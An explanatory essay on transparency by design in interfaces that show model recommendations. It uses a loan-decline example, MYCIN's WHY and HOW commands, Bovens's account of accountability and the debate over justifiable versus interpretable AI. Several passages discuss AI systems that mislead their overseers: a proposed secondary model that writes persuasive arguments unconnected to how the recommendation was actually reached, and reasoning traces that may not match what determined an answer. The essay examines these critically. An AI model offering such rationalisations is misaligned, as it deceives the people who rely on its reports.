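# Transparency by design in interfaces that display model recommendations, and whether it supports accountability

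## What is a transparent interface, and what is accountability?

Transparency by design means planning software from the start so that users can inspect the basis for its outputs. It comes up most often for systems that make recommendations to a person, such as a bank clerk or a nurse, who then accepts or refuses them. Advocates hope that people who can see the basis for a recommendation will judge it better, and that somebody will then be able to answer for the result, but either could happen without the other.

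Here, a model is a program that turns information about a case into an output, usually by applying patterns learned from past cases. The output is a recommendation when it proposes an action or an answer to a person who is free to refuse it. The interface is everything through which that person receives the recommendation, including the wording on the screen, the buttons, and whatever opens on a click. An explanation display is any part of the interface meant to show why the model recommends what it does. Examples include a list of the most important factors, a highlighted patch on an X-ray, and a paragraph of reasoning above a chatbot's answer.

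The word "transparency" is too broad to use without a definition. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists seven existing definitions, including telling consumers how a company collects their data and publishing enough detail for other researchers to reproduce a system's performance. The sense that matters for an interface is narrower and concerns what a user can find out about a displayed recommendation while using the system.

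### One loan application

Suppose a loan officer opens an application and reads "decline, default risk 31%". The average applicant's risk is 10%. The recommendation comes from a model the bank bought from a vendor.

That short line combines an estimate with a policy. The estimate is that out of a hundred applicants similar to this one on the model's inputs, about 31 would stop repaying and 69 would not. The policy is "decline", because somebody chose a cut-off above which the system advises refusal. With a higher cut-off, the same 31% could have produced "approve". If the officer declines, nobody will learn whether this applicant would have repaid.

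| Who | What they would want to know |
|---|---|
| The loan officer | What moved the figure from 10% to 31%? Does the model take account of what I know about this person? How often is it wrong on cases like this? |
| The applicant (the decision subject) | Why did the bank refuse me? Did it have my details right? What would I have to change? |
| The bank | Is the model turning away good customers? Does it treat some groups worse than others? Do officers follow it when they should? |
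| The vendor | Where does the model fail, and how can we fix it without showing competitors how it works? |
| A later reviewer, such as an auditor | What was on the screen that day? What did the officer do with it, and why? Who approved the cut-off? |

The questions in the table are illustrative, but similar ones appear throughout the research. For *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) drew on 222 papers and looked at which question each assumed a user would have. The questions in work on "explainability" tend to be the officer's, such as whether to trust this prediction and how to add one's own knowledge to the decision. Those in work on "debuggability" are the questions of someone who wants to find and correct errors. The questions under "accountability" go beyond using the system, to whether its decisions are fair and how it affects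 people's working practices. Eiband and colleagues concede that researchers have not always got these questions from actual users.

The officer's trust in the model is also distinct from the officer's reliance on it. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) borrows a definition of trust as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because they have positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. Reliance is acting on the recommendation. An officer who calls the model a black box in a staff survey, but clicks "decline" every time it advises declining, distrusts the model and still relies on it. Another may think highly of the model but overrule it whenever the applicant makes a good impression. Only reliance affects the applicant, so a study showing that people trust a system more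 after seeing an explanation does not show that they decide differently or better.

### From WHY and HOW to the reasoning panel

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, is usually cited as the ancestor of today's explanation displays. It was an expert system whose knowledge consisted of if-then rules acquired from specialists, each with a number for how strongly the conclusion followed. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall that explanation was not a primary focus at first. Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP to help with debugging. At the weekly meetings, the group realised that showing the same rule in English would partly explain to a physician why the program was asking its question. Randall Davis later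 turned RULE into WHY and added a companion command, HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, reproduces a session with MYCIN. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program displays the rule behind the question. MYCIN has already established the organism's gram stain, its rod shape and its response to oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also did not begin in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on MYCIN's scale, that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up the chain of reasoning and shows that the program needs the family to identify the organism. HOW moves down the chain. When the physician uses it to ask about the gram stain, the program replies that the physician supplied that fact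 at question 11. Stepping through the reasoning on request is an early form of progressive disclosure, in which an interface shows a little first and more when the user asks.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a "history tree", a record of each goal it had pursued, each rule it had tried and whether the rule had succeeded. Its explanations were translations of rules that had actually run. But the rules did not contain the medical mechanisms that made them true, which Buchanan and Shortliffe call support knowledge. A physician could therefore learn exactly how MYCIN had reached its advice (interpretability) and still have no good reason to think the advice was right (justifiability).

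Buchanan and Shortliffe give a reason for wanting explanations that sounds like accountability. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they must understand a program's advice before acting on it. But Buchanan and Shortliffe also list persuasion and acceptance as reasons, and these can work against accountability, since a persuasive display will also persuade when the advice is wrong. The 200 physicians their group surveyed ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. This shows what physicians wanted, but not whether explanations would have improved their decisions.

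The conflict of aims carried over to online shops and film services when they began to explain their suggestions. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) trace the purposes of explanation in recommender systems back to the expert-systems list. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims, including transparency, trust, persuasiveness and effectiveness, which they define as helping users make good decisions. They warn that the aims can be incompatible and that any evaluation has to state which one it measures. For example, a line such as "because you watched this" may leave a customer satisfied with a poor choice.

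MYCIN could translate its rules into English, but the neural networks that came later compute with huge tables of numbers and have no such rules to translate. Researchers in explainable AI try to provide some explanation anyway. Mei and colleagues describe several of their methods. One trains a simpler model to imitate the complex one, so that people can study the imitation. Another marks the parts of the input most strongly associated with the output. A third looks for a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have produced a different result. For example, a longer credit history might have changed "decline" to "approve". Most of these are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the output exists. Mei and colleagues think maps and scores that report associations without causes are useful to experts looking for faults. They doubt that it is honest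 to show them to ordinary users, who may come to trust a system without good reason.

With language models, explanations are again written in sentences. Many current chatbots generate a reasoning trace, which is text the model writes before its final answer, and show it or a summary of it in a panel that the user can open. The display looks much like MYCIN's reply to WHY, but the resemblance is partly misleading. MYCIN's reply came from a log of the rules that had produced its conclusion, while a reasoning trace is more model output, and researchers have to test whether it matches what determined the answer (its faithfulness). Mei and colleagues had already noted that the written rationales researchers were getting from models by 2023 sometimes disagreed with the decisions they accompanied.

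### Where the phrase "transparency by design" comes from

Several writers have used the phrase "transparency by design". Hildebrandt (2013), in *Profile Transparency by Design?*, used it to discuss the profiles that computers compile about people. The chapter starts from due process, in the broad sense that people can in practice contest decisions that matter to their lives. To contest a decision, a person has to know about it and be able to foresee its effects. In the loan example, that person is the applicant, who never sees the officer's screen.

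Engineers have also used "transparency by design" to describe a property of a model. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka et al., 2018) presents a neural network that answers questions about pictures in steps. Each step produces an attention mask, a map of the regions of the picture the network uses at that step. In one example, the network counts the large metal cylinders in a scene, and a viewer can follow the masks to see how it arrives at two. An architecture like this implies nothing about users or organisations. For example, a bank could put an equally inspectable model behind a screen that shows only "decline, default risk 31%".

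Felzmann and colleagues mean something wider. Their template is privacy by design, Ann Cavoukian's idea from the 1990s that companies should build privacy protection into a product from the outset, which the European Union later wrote into Article 25 of its General Data Protection Regulation. They propose nine principles for transparency, in three phases:

- When designing the system, developers should plan for transparency from the beginning, treat it as something that runs through the whole decision process, and fit the information to its audience.
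- When informing people about it, they should explain what data the system uses and how, the criteria for decisions and what justifies them, and the risks together with the steps taken against them.
- When running it, the organisation should keep the system open to audit, respond to queries and concerns, and publish regular reports on its use and accuracy.

This would put the cut-off and the reasons for it next to the 31% on the loan officer's screen. But much of the list concerns things that are not on the screen. Auditors would run typical and atypical applicants through the model and check the results, and an applicant with a complaint would find the telephone number of a qualified person. Felzmann and colleagues write mainly for engineers, and they admit that the framework is a tool for reflection and supplies no technical method. They also wrote it for automated decisions, which they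 define as having no human involvement. Because the loan case involves an officer, disclosing where human discretion enters, an item in their second phase, is especially important there.

In *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems*, Schelenz, Segal and Gal (2020) define transparency as a practice of system design that gives users understandable information about why and how the system produces an outcome. They turn this definition into a checklist of 23 questions for designers, covering input, processing, output and user control. They tested the checklist on Facebook, Netflix, YouTube, Spotify and Amazon by grading what a registered user could find, and did the grading themselves. The questions about control matter because information is of little help to users who can't act on it. However, Schelenz and colleagues warn that people who merely feel in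 control may share more data than they otherwise would.

### Accountability, part by part

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European government and wanted a definition narrow enough that an observer could check whether it applied. In everyday speech, "accountable" often means little more than "responsible" or "well run". Later writing keeps the outline of Bovens's definition, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives the usual sequence as reason-giving, debate and consequences.

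**The actor** can be a person or an organisation, here the officer or the bank. Choosing between them is hard because the vendor's engineers picked the training data, a committee approved the cut-off and the officer clicked the button. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, start with whoever is at the top, pick any member, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, and it also needs the best records of who did what.

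A model cannot be the actor in Bovens's scheme, because it cannot bear any consequence for a bad loan decision. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) also observes that AI systems lack the legal personhood an actor would need. It suggests treating the system as a "proxy actor", whose written rationales auditors can examine as if they were its account, and presents this as an auditing method that implies no culpability. That seems a reasonable way to study a model.

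**The forum** must be a specific person or body. For the officer it might be a manager, and for the bank a regulator or a court. These forums ask about different things (the manager about losses, the court about legality), which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. In this scheme, the officer reading an explanation display is the one who will have to answer, rather than a forum holding the model to account. The display informs the officer, and the forum learns what it contained only if someone has stored it.

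**The account** covers the actor's conduct, which here is refusing the loan. It includes what the model computed and the officer's reason for following it, but no display contains that reason. "The system put the risk at 31%" partly explains the refusal but doesn't justify it.

**Questioning** lets the forum test whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. A stored copy of the screen can show that the model used an income figure, but the forum has to ask the officer whether they compared that figure with the payslips.

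**Judgment** applies a standard to the conduct, such as lending law or the bank's own policy. The standard comes from outside the interface.

**Consequences** range from fines and dismissal to bad publicity. Bovens requires only that they be possible, which he says separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The forum does not have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people.

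The scheme also excludes some things that look like accountability. If the software prevented the officer from approving anyone above 30%, it would control the officer effectively, but the officer would not have to justify anything to anyone. Bovens argues that openness is not enough either, because it does not guarantee scrutiny by a specific forum. Felzmann and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia, where every edit is publicly documented but someone who posts a falsehood may never have to defend it or face consequences.

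So an explanation display can supply at most material for the account and for some of the questions, and accountability may not even require one. Felzmann and colleagues cite the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, which holds that organisations should answer for decisions made by the algorithms they use even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms work. On that view, a regulator could hold the bank fully to account for a screen that showed only the 31%.

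It is unclear whether a display helps where a forum does exist. Bovens notes that actors anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust their conduct. An officer who expects questions might use the listed factors to check the file before declining, or might equally paste them into the record unread as a defence.

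## How does a justifiable recommendation differ from an interpretable one?

Suppose the bank adds an explanation display to the loan officer's screen. The officer now reads, under "decline, default risk 31%", that the applicant's neighbourhood raised the figure by nine percentage points. If the explanation is accurate, the model would have put the risk at 22% with an average neighbourhood, below the bank's cut-off of 25%, and would have recommended approval. The officer now knows that the neighbourhood changed the recommendation, but still has to decide whether an address is a fair reason to refuse someone a loan.

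Philosophers of action distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations that move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not anybody acts on them. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) illustrate the difference with John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish for a test completely explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

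The distinction between motivating and normative reasons needs adjusting for models, because a model has no motives. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, suggest counting any information that helped determine a system's output as one of its motivating reasons, without implying that the system is aware of anything. In this loose sense, the neighbourhood was one of the loan model's motivating reasons. Interpretability gives people access to motivating reasons, while justifiability gives them access to normative ones.

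A recommendation can be interpretable without being justifiable. "Your neighbourhood raised the score" may describe the model accurately but give no justification for the decision. The model may also be right for a bad reason. If the applicant lost their job last week and the model has no employment data, refusal may be the correct decision even though only the address pushed the score over the cut-off. An officer who studied the model's workings would not learn about the job loss, which is what justifies the refusal.

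### Trust without understanding

Babic and colleagues think that the demand for explanations rests on the false assumption that people can trust a system only if they understand it.

People can trust something without understanding how it works. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust it because it has been tested and because they believe the regulator cares about their safety.

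Second, understanding a rule is not enough to justify it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open rule for managing a queue for donated organs. It weighs all the accepted factors properly, but it also reduces the likelihood of a fair allocation by a tenth for any patient who drives a red sports car. Anyone can understand this rule, and understanding it would make them trust it less.

The third premise is that post-hoc explanation tools don't provide understanding. The popular methods LIME and SHAP describe a complex model's output with a simpler approximation. Babic and colleagues object that an approximation that fits one refused applicant won't fit the next, so each receives a rationalisation.

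The fourth is that normative reasons are what people should want. An American appeals court normally examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, rather than trying to discover what really moved the judge. Babic and colleagues apply the same thinking to Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A justification for Tom would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival with those of other patients. It might also rest on fixed commitments, such as never taking race into account. Some outcomes would be very hard to justify this way, such as their example of a queue in which 50 White patients aged 51 to 60 and in poor health hold the first 50 places, and 50 Black patients aged 21 to 30 and in good health hold the rest.

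They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without being able to explain it. They still favour interpretable models for critical decisions where such models work.

This carries over only partly to the loan. Paracetamol earned its reputation in trials where researchers could observe what happened to the patients. The bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its evidence of reliability doesn't cover them. A lender could partly fill this gap, for example by approving a random sample of applicants below its usual standard, but that costs money.

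The sports car example shows that understanding a process doesn't guarantee trust in it, but also that understanding is useful for withdrawing trust from a process that doesn't deserve it. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that learning how a process works can be enough to make someone distrust it. If an opaque model had hidden the rule, overall performance statistics would probably not have revealed it, since few patients drive red sports cars. A hospital could then have sincerely but wrongly justified the queue by citing need and survival.

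The commitment about race is even harder to reconcile with the argument. It prohibits a particular ground for decisions, so nobody can establish that the hospital has kept it without finding out what influenced the ranking. For standards of this kind, a fact about the model's motivating reasons is part of the justification. Babic and colleagues acknowledge the same exception in the appeals court analogy, where evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter however good the written opinion was. Their argument therefore works better for standards about outcomes, such as treating the sickest first, than for standards about grounds, which include much of what people mean by discrimination.

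### Can justification replace transparency altogether?

Some philosophers go further and argue that a justifiable algorithm does not need to be transparent, by which they mean that its inner workings are open. They argue that justifiability serves every goal for which people seek transparency at least as well as transparency does. The four goals they consider are treating like cases alike, helping people plan to avoid bad outcomes, letting them challenge decisions, and giving them grounds for trust.

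They start from the premise that a decision is correct when it meets the standards appropriate to its setting. A treatment, for instance, should fit the patient's interests and values. Instead of the features that make a decision correct, models usually compute with proxies, which are variables that tend to occur with those features. Looking inside the model therefore reveals the proxies, and a user who doesn't know what they stand for learns little.

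Justifiable AI is a proposed hypothetical design with two parts. A primary model, which may be a complete black box, makes the recommendation. A secondary model, trained on the relevant subject matter and on moral philosophy, generates an argument that the recommendation is correct. This argument need not match how the primary model reached its output. The user checks the argument and accepts or rejects the recommendation.

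A medical case shows the appeal of justifiable recommendations. Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but with nausea, mouth ulcers and little appetite. He comes from a food-centred culture and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy eating. His physician, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with several things that matter to the choice. If the system displayed its actual factors, Dave and Susan would learn that it had used his ethnicity, and Dave might reject good advice as a result. A justification would instead draw Susan's attention to how much eating matters to Dave, which she had recorded in her notes and then overlooked.

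A similar argument applies to the other goals. An applicant planning ahead is better off meeting reasonable lending standards than working around one model's quirks. A person challenging a decision should have to show that it fails the proper standards, and how the algorithm reached it doesn't matter. Professionals who can evaluate an argument are better able to take responsibility for following it, which gives others a reason to trust them.

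Babic and colleagues would reject the secondary model. They want people to write the justifications, because data about what people believe or prefer cannot settle which ethical principle should take priority. They are sceptical that automation could ever be acceptable, but do not rule it out.

Even with that worry set aside, Dave's case is convenient because Susan can check the argument against her own notes without knowing anything about the model. Baum and colleagues describe a very similar disagreement and reach the opposite conclusion. Herbert, a human resources manager, has put a candidate named April in his top three for her relevant experience, her grades from Yale and her foreign language, but the system has left her out. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of strengths soon move on to better jobs, which would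 make those strengths a reason not to hire her. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary.

Suppose a secondary model now presents Herbert with an argument that candidates like April tend to leave. He needs to know whether the primary model really found that pattern or the secondary model made it up, and her application can't tell him. The choice between the two positions seems to depend on whether the user can verify the reason from the file. If he can, it doesn't matter where the reason came from, but if the reason is a statistical pattern, he has to know how it is connected to the data. The second situation will be common because much of the value of prediction models lies in finding patterns that people miss.

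Herbert might go with whichever of them has the better track record. Baum and colleagues concede that this helps when the records differ. But the two may be equally good, and a track record is hard to establish in hiring.

### Finding a bad proxy

In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues reported on an American health care algorithm that used expected medical spending as a proxy for medical need when allocating resources to patients. At the same level of spending, Black patients were much sicker than White patients, so the algorithm could predict spending accurately and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

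Defenders of the stronger claim argue that the case supports them, because knowing exactly how the algorithm calculated spending would not have told anyone whether need was the right criterion or whether spending tracked it. They add that spending might be a good proxy if the right criterion were expected benefit, so someone has to decide which criterion is right before anyone can judge the proxy.

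They are right that nobody needs the model's internal weights to find this fault. An investigator does need to know that the score predicts spending, and needs records of how ill the patients were and which group they belonged to. But what the score predicts is a fact about the system's design, which somebody has to disclose. Arguments generated patient by patient could easily have concealed the problem, because "stable condition, few recent hospital visits" is a sensible reason for giving one patient a low priority and looks just as sensible for the next.

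Neighbourhood is a different kind of proxy from spending, because the loan model uses it as an input, whereas the health algorithm predicted spending. Displaying the model's factors can help directly here. Baum and colleagues point out that if Herbert saw April's postcode, college and hobbies among the decisive factors, he might recognise a historically Black college and a mainly Black neighbourhood. The display would not prove discrimination, but he could then check how the system rated similar candidates. An auditor could also find the problem without a display, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the address.

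Defenders of the stronger claim prefer to rely on audits. They describe Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, whom a bank refuses, saying that his score is below 720. The bank rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Each threshold is reasonable on its own, and no banker remembers enough other cases to notice that there are two. The defenders propose auditing the stated reasons for consistency. They also argue that transparent models need audits just as much, because, for historical reasons, race is correlated with income, savings and much else that bears on repayment. They hold that finding race or a stand-in for it among the factors doesn't by itself show that the procedure is unfair.

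An audit of stated reasons would catch Sam's bank, because those reasons include the thresholds. It might miss a secondary model that gave a credit score as the reason for Sam, a short job history for the next applicant and high rent for the one after, because none of these reasons contradicts another. To find the bias, the auditor would have to compare outcomes for similar applicants, which requires access to the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings.

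The stronger claim therefore holds up fairly well against people who insist on seeing inside the model. But it does not show that organisations can do without wider transparency about what the system predicts, what data it learned from and how it treats different groups. Its defenders accept the need for some of this transparency, since they would require disclosure about training data and validation.

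They also argue that fairness depends on how the human decides, so a biased algorithm need not make the procedure unfair if the banker reasons consistently. That is plausible if the banker reads the argument, weighs it and adopts its reasons. If the banker clicks "decline" without reading it, only the model's reasons have affected the applicant.

### Persuasive arguments for wrong recommendations

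A secondary model that always generates arguments for the primary model's output will do so even when that output is wrong. Defenders of Justifiable AI acknowledge this danger and offer three replies.

1. Whether an argument contains a genuine justification is a separate question from whether people can recognise one.
2. Developers can make the primary model more reliable, which reduces the number of wrong recommendations that come with an argument attached.
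3. People are better at finding mistakes in other people's arguments than at producing sound arguments from scratch. Peer review works on this principle.

The first reply is correct, but the practical objection still holds. A bank buys a display to improve its officers' decisions, and a sound argument will not improve those decisions if officers cannot distinguish it from an unsound one.

Improving the model's accuracy reduces the number of errors but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to catch. A model that is right 95% of the time will still issue 50 wrong recommendations in every thousand, each with its own argument. Catching those 50 depends on discrimination, meaning how much more often officers accept right recommendations than wrong ones, and a more accurate model doesn't improve that.

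The third should compare an officer who sees a justification with one who sees only the 31%, or the 31% and the model's actual factors. It hardly matters that inventing a justification for the model's advice would be harder than checking one, because an officer doesn't need to invent one. Also, peer reviewers are experts and usually have more time than a loan officer with a queue of applications.

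The replies rest on the idea that any argument for a wrong conclusion must contain some mistake, which an expert has a chance of finding. Some mistakes are easy to find, such as an invented credit score that differs from the one on file. But arguments about loans are rarely meant as proofs, so a wrong refusal can rely on facts that are all true and relevant, such as two missed payments, and leave out that the applicant missed them during a short illness and has since repaid everything. Defenders of Justifiable AI rightly count this omission as an error, but the officer can spot it only by already knowing about the illness or by looking into the applicant's circumstances. The philosophical case can't settle how often people catch faulty arguments, so that question needs experiments.

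### What the critics want people to know

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the whole problem. Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read, and disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, give a miniature example for credit:

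Score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

The bank refuses anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The formula is both the model and its explanation. If the bank added a term for the neighbourhood, everyone with access to the formula would see it and could object.

Babic and colleagues reply that simple models are hard to build for images, text and other data with very many variables, and that developers of the largest models won't give them up. This objection is weaker for a lender that uses a few dozen figures about each applicant. But a readable formula doesn't show why a default should have a weight of 0.5 or where the threshold should be. With Rudin's approach, the officer can fully interpret the model, but most of the work of justifying its recommendations remains.

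Baum and colleagues start from the widely held view that people are morally responsible for an action only if they were in a position to know what they were doing, under the description that matters. Someone who flicks a light switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, suppose Herbert follows the recommendation of an accredited system and rejects April, and the system was biased in a way he could not have discovered. He knows that he is rejecting her but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody is. Baum and colleagues want the system to display its motivating reasons to close this gap in responsibility. They argue that displaying normative reasons would not close it, because systems make mistakes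 and the person in charge has to be able to see them.

A generated argument could widen the gap, because Herbert would have even less cause to suspect bias if the secondary model offered him a respectable case for rejecting April. However, Baum and colleagues accept approximations more readily than Babic and colleagues do. People also simplify when they explain their own conduct, and a simpler model that behaves like the original on similar cases may be good enough. Whether real displays meet that standard depends on how faithful they are to the original model.

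Schmidt and colleagues (2025) make a related objection about knowledge. A belief can be true and well supported but still fall short of knowledge if it could easily have been false. The officer may correctly believe that the loan should be refused because the screen cites missed payments. But if the model based its recommendation on the address, a reliable payer from the same street might have received the same recommendation with an equally convincing argument, so the officer is right partly by luck.

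Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) look for transparency about the whole system. They propose "design publicity", under which an organisation publishes what the algorithm is for, how well it achieves that goal and what evidence supports the measurement. This would have been useful in the health care case, because people who read that the score predicts spending could ask whether spending is the right thing to predict. It helps less with a single disagreement. If Susan knows that the system is right 95% of the time and still disagrees with it about Dave, she has a reason to hesitate but can't tell from its record what she has missed.

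These proposals suit different people. The officer needs information about this applicant, and an auditor needs the goal and the performance figures. A rule that a screen must be "transparent" or "justifiable" does not specify which information it must show.

### Three things called justification

So far, "justification" has meant both an argument for a single output and a defence of an entire system. In the literature on displays it has at least three meanings, so a designer who asks for "a justification" could get any of them.

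In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) use "justification" to mean the reasons behind one output, in terms that someone without statistical training can follow. Unlike Justifiable AI, their method builds the text from the model's own calculations. It computes an effect and an importance for each input. The effect is the input's weight in the model multiplied by its value in this case. The importance is the same weight multiplied by the input's average value among cases that belong to the predicted class. The method compares the two to assign each input a role. An input with high importance and a high effect is normal evidence. One with high importance and a low effect is missing evidence, meaning that the model made its prediction without a factor that usually supports it. Other inputs are counter-evidence. The program then describes these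 roles in sentences.

It would help a loan officer to know when expected evidence is missing. A note such as "Heavy debt, the usual ground for refusal, is absent here" is a good reason to look again, and a plain list of the largest factors would omit it. But the method restates the model's motivating reasons as evidence without assessing whether they are good reasons. If an applicant's neighbourhood had a large effect on a recommendation to refuse, the method would present it as evidence for refusal.

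Biran and McKeown tested the method on predictions of whether share prices would rise. Thirty-three people without financial expertise decided which stocks to buy after seeing no justification, a chart, text, or both. Accuracy rose from 24% with no justification to 32% with both, and the share of choices that agreed with the model fell from 85% to 81%. Biran and McKeown take this as a sign that the justifications helped people notice the model's errors. But their figures for accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 79% of the stocks went up, so a participant who bought every stock would have been right that often. Even with both displays, only 68% of the stocks that people bought went up. The justifications made very cautious investors somewhat less cautious in a rising market, which is not much evidence that the participants could tell good predictions from bad.

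In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) define a justification as a description of the norms and values that guide a system's deployment, as distinct from generated text that rationalises individual outputs. Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects, until the authorities stopped it in 2020. One sample display asks whether a wrong classification could harm people and gives considerations on both sides. The other lists the ethical principles that the institution said it had followed, and they suggest adding a sheet on whether the institution met those principles in practice.

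They want such texts to be open to challenge and to include several points of view. They also warn that justifications without factual explanations to ground them can satisfy readers while misinforming them about a system that discriminates. Tajouri and colleagues give an example similar to the loan case. A company's software rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent district, and the company says it hires locally to support the community. This respectable norm may conceal the use of addresses to exclude poorer or ethnic minority candidates. Only information about what the software does, and to whom, would expose this.

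The third sense is **a case that the affected person can contest**. Tajouri and colleagues attribute it to Henin and Le Métayer, for whom an explanation conveys knowledge about the system, while a justification measures the outcome against an external standard such as a law or an ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this with a dialogue in which a lender refuses an applicant whose debts exceed 45% of income, citing its credit policy and the consumer credit code. The applicant answers that they have just obtained a permanent job. The lender replies that the limit exists to prevent over-indebtedness and has to apply to everyone. Each side can now dispute the figure or the rule.

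Schmude et al. (2025) make a similar distinction between explainability, which helps people understand decisions, and contestability, which lets people challenge and appeal them. Alfrink et al. extend contestability to a system's whole life, including its design. On that view, an applicant should be able to dispute the use of neighbourhoods in general, not only the figure for their own street.

Tajouri and colleagues disagree with Henin and Le Métayer on two points. They think a justification does not need an external norm, and that it succeeds when its recipient can endorse the reasons after deliberation, even if the outcome is unwelcome. French university admissions show why the recipient matters. The designers of the national platform, Parcoursup, defend it as lawful. Rejected applicants mostly do not dispute this, but they believe good students deserve a place on the course they want,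 and defending the platform's legality does not address that objection. Regional education authorities receive around 23,000 appeals a year. Individual departments may also receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons, and many applicants get a standard reply.

Acceptance is a risky test of a justification, though, because one refused applicant might accept a false reason and another might reject a good one. Buchanan and Shortliffe's pairing of understanding with persuasion has the same problem. An interface team that measured only whether people accepted its justifications would be rewarding persuasion.

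### What each would put on the screen

| What the screen offers | What it might contain in the loan case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasons (interpretability) | "Neighbourhood: +9 points. Missed payments: +7. Other factors: +5." | Whether these are fair grounds for refusal |
| Reasons for this output, as in Biran and McKeown | "Two missed payments support refusal. Heavy debt, the usual ground, is absent." | Whether the model's evidence is good evidence |
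| Norms behind the deployment, as in Kolářová and Schmude | "The credit committee set the cut-off at 25% to limit losses. A lower cut-off would refuse more people who would have repaid." | Whether the system lives up to them, and whether they fit this applicant |
| A contestable case, after Henin and Le Métayer | "Rule applied: section 4 of the lending policy. Facts relied on: two missed payments. To dispute either, contact the review team." | Whether the reviewer can and will change the decision |

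No row can replace the others. An officer who sees only the first row knows about the neighbourhood but not the policy, while one who sees only the third may defend the policy in good faith without knowing that the address decided the case.

The officer should also treat a line such as "Two missed payments support refusal" differently depending on whether it came from the model's own calculation, a secondary model's argument or a colleague who read the file. If it came from a secondary model, an accurate heading would be "An argument for refusing", not "Why the model recommended this", and a designer might place the best argument for approval beside it.

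The norms are the same for every applicant, so the officer needs to be able to look them up easily but doesn't need them on screen all the time. To contest a refusal, the applicant needs to know the rule, the facts and how to reach a reviewer. The refusal letter has to include all three because the applicant never sees the officer's screen.

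## Which interface choices let users inspect the steps behind a recommendation?

A bank can show users the steps behind a recommendation only if its software records them. MYCIN could answer WHY and HOW questions only because it logged every rule it tried. If a vendor's credit model returns only a figure such as 31%, the interface can't list the factors behind it. At a minimum, the bank needs to record the applicant's data on the day of the decision, the model version, the score, the cut-off and each factor's contribution. With the data and the version, someone can rerun the case later, provided the vendor still has the old model. Otherwise, if an applicant refused in March complains in June, nobody may be able to recover the grounds for the refusal.

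### What to show, when, and what the user can do with it

Designers can then choose between several kinds of object to put on the screen. Each of them leaves something out.

- A score ("31%") ranks the applicant but gives the officer nothing to check.
- A factor list shows what moved the score. It usually omits the records behind the factors and the reason for their weights.
- A rule path, like MYCIN's replies, shows each condition and whether the case met it, but not why the rule is sound.
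- Similar cases let the officer compare this applicant with earlier ones. Somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and the bank knows the outcome only for people it lent to.
- Sources, such as a link to the lending policy, let the user check a claim against something outside the model. They don't show whether the model used the source.
- A reasoning trace lets the user check the facts and arithmetic that a language model wrote down, but reading it won't establish whether they determined the answer.
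- A log of tool calls lists what a language model did beyond writing text, such as which database it searched and what came back. The surrounding software writes this log, so it is a record of events, but it leaves out what the model made of the results.

An interface can show any of these raw or in summary. Summaries save reading time but can hide a lot of detail. On the loan officer's screen, "Other factors: +5" could combine five small factors, or one that added 15 points and another that subtracted 10.

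A display that appears by default, rather than on request, reaches even people who wouldn't think to ask for it or would rather not have it. The bank can also withhold the recommendation until the officer has entered their own view. Experiments are needed to tell whether this improves decisions, but it certainly improves the record, because a reviewer can check whether the officer changed their view after seeing the recommendation.

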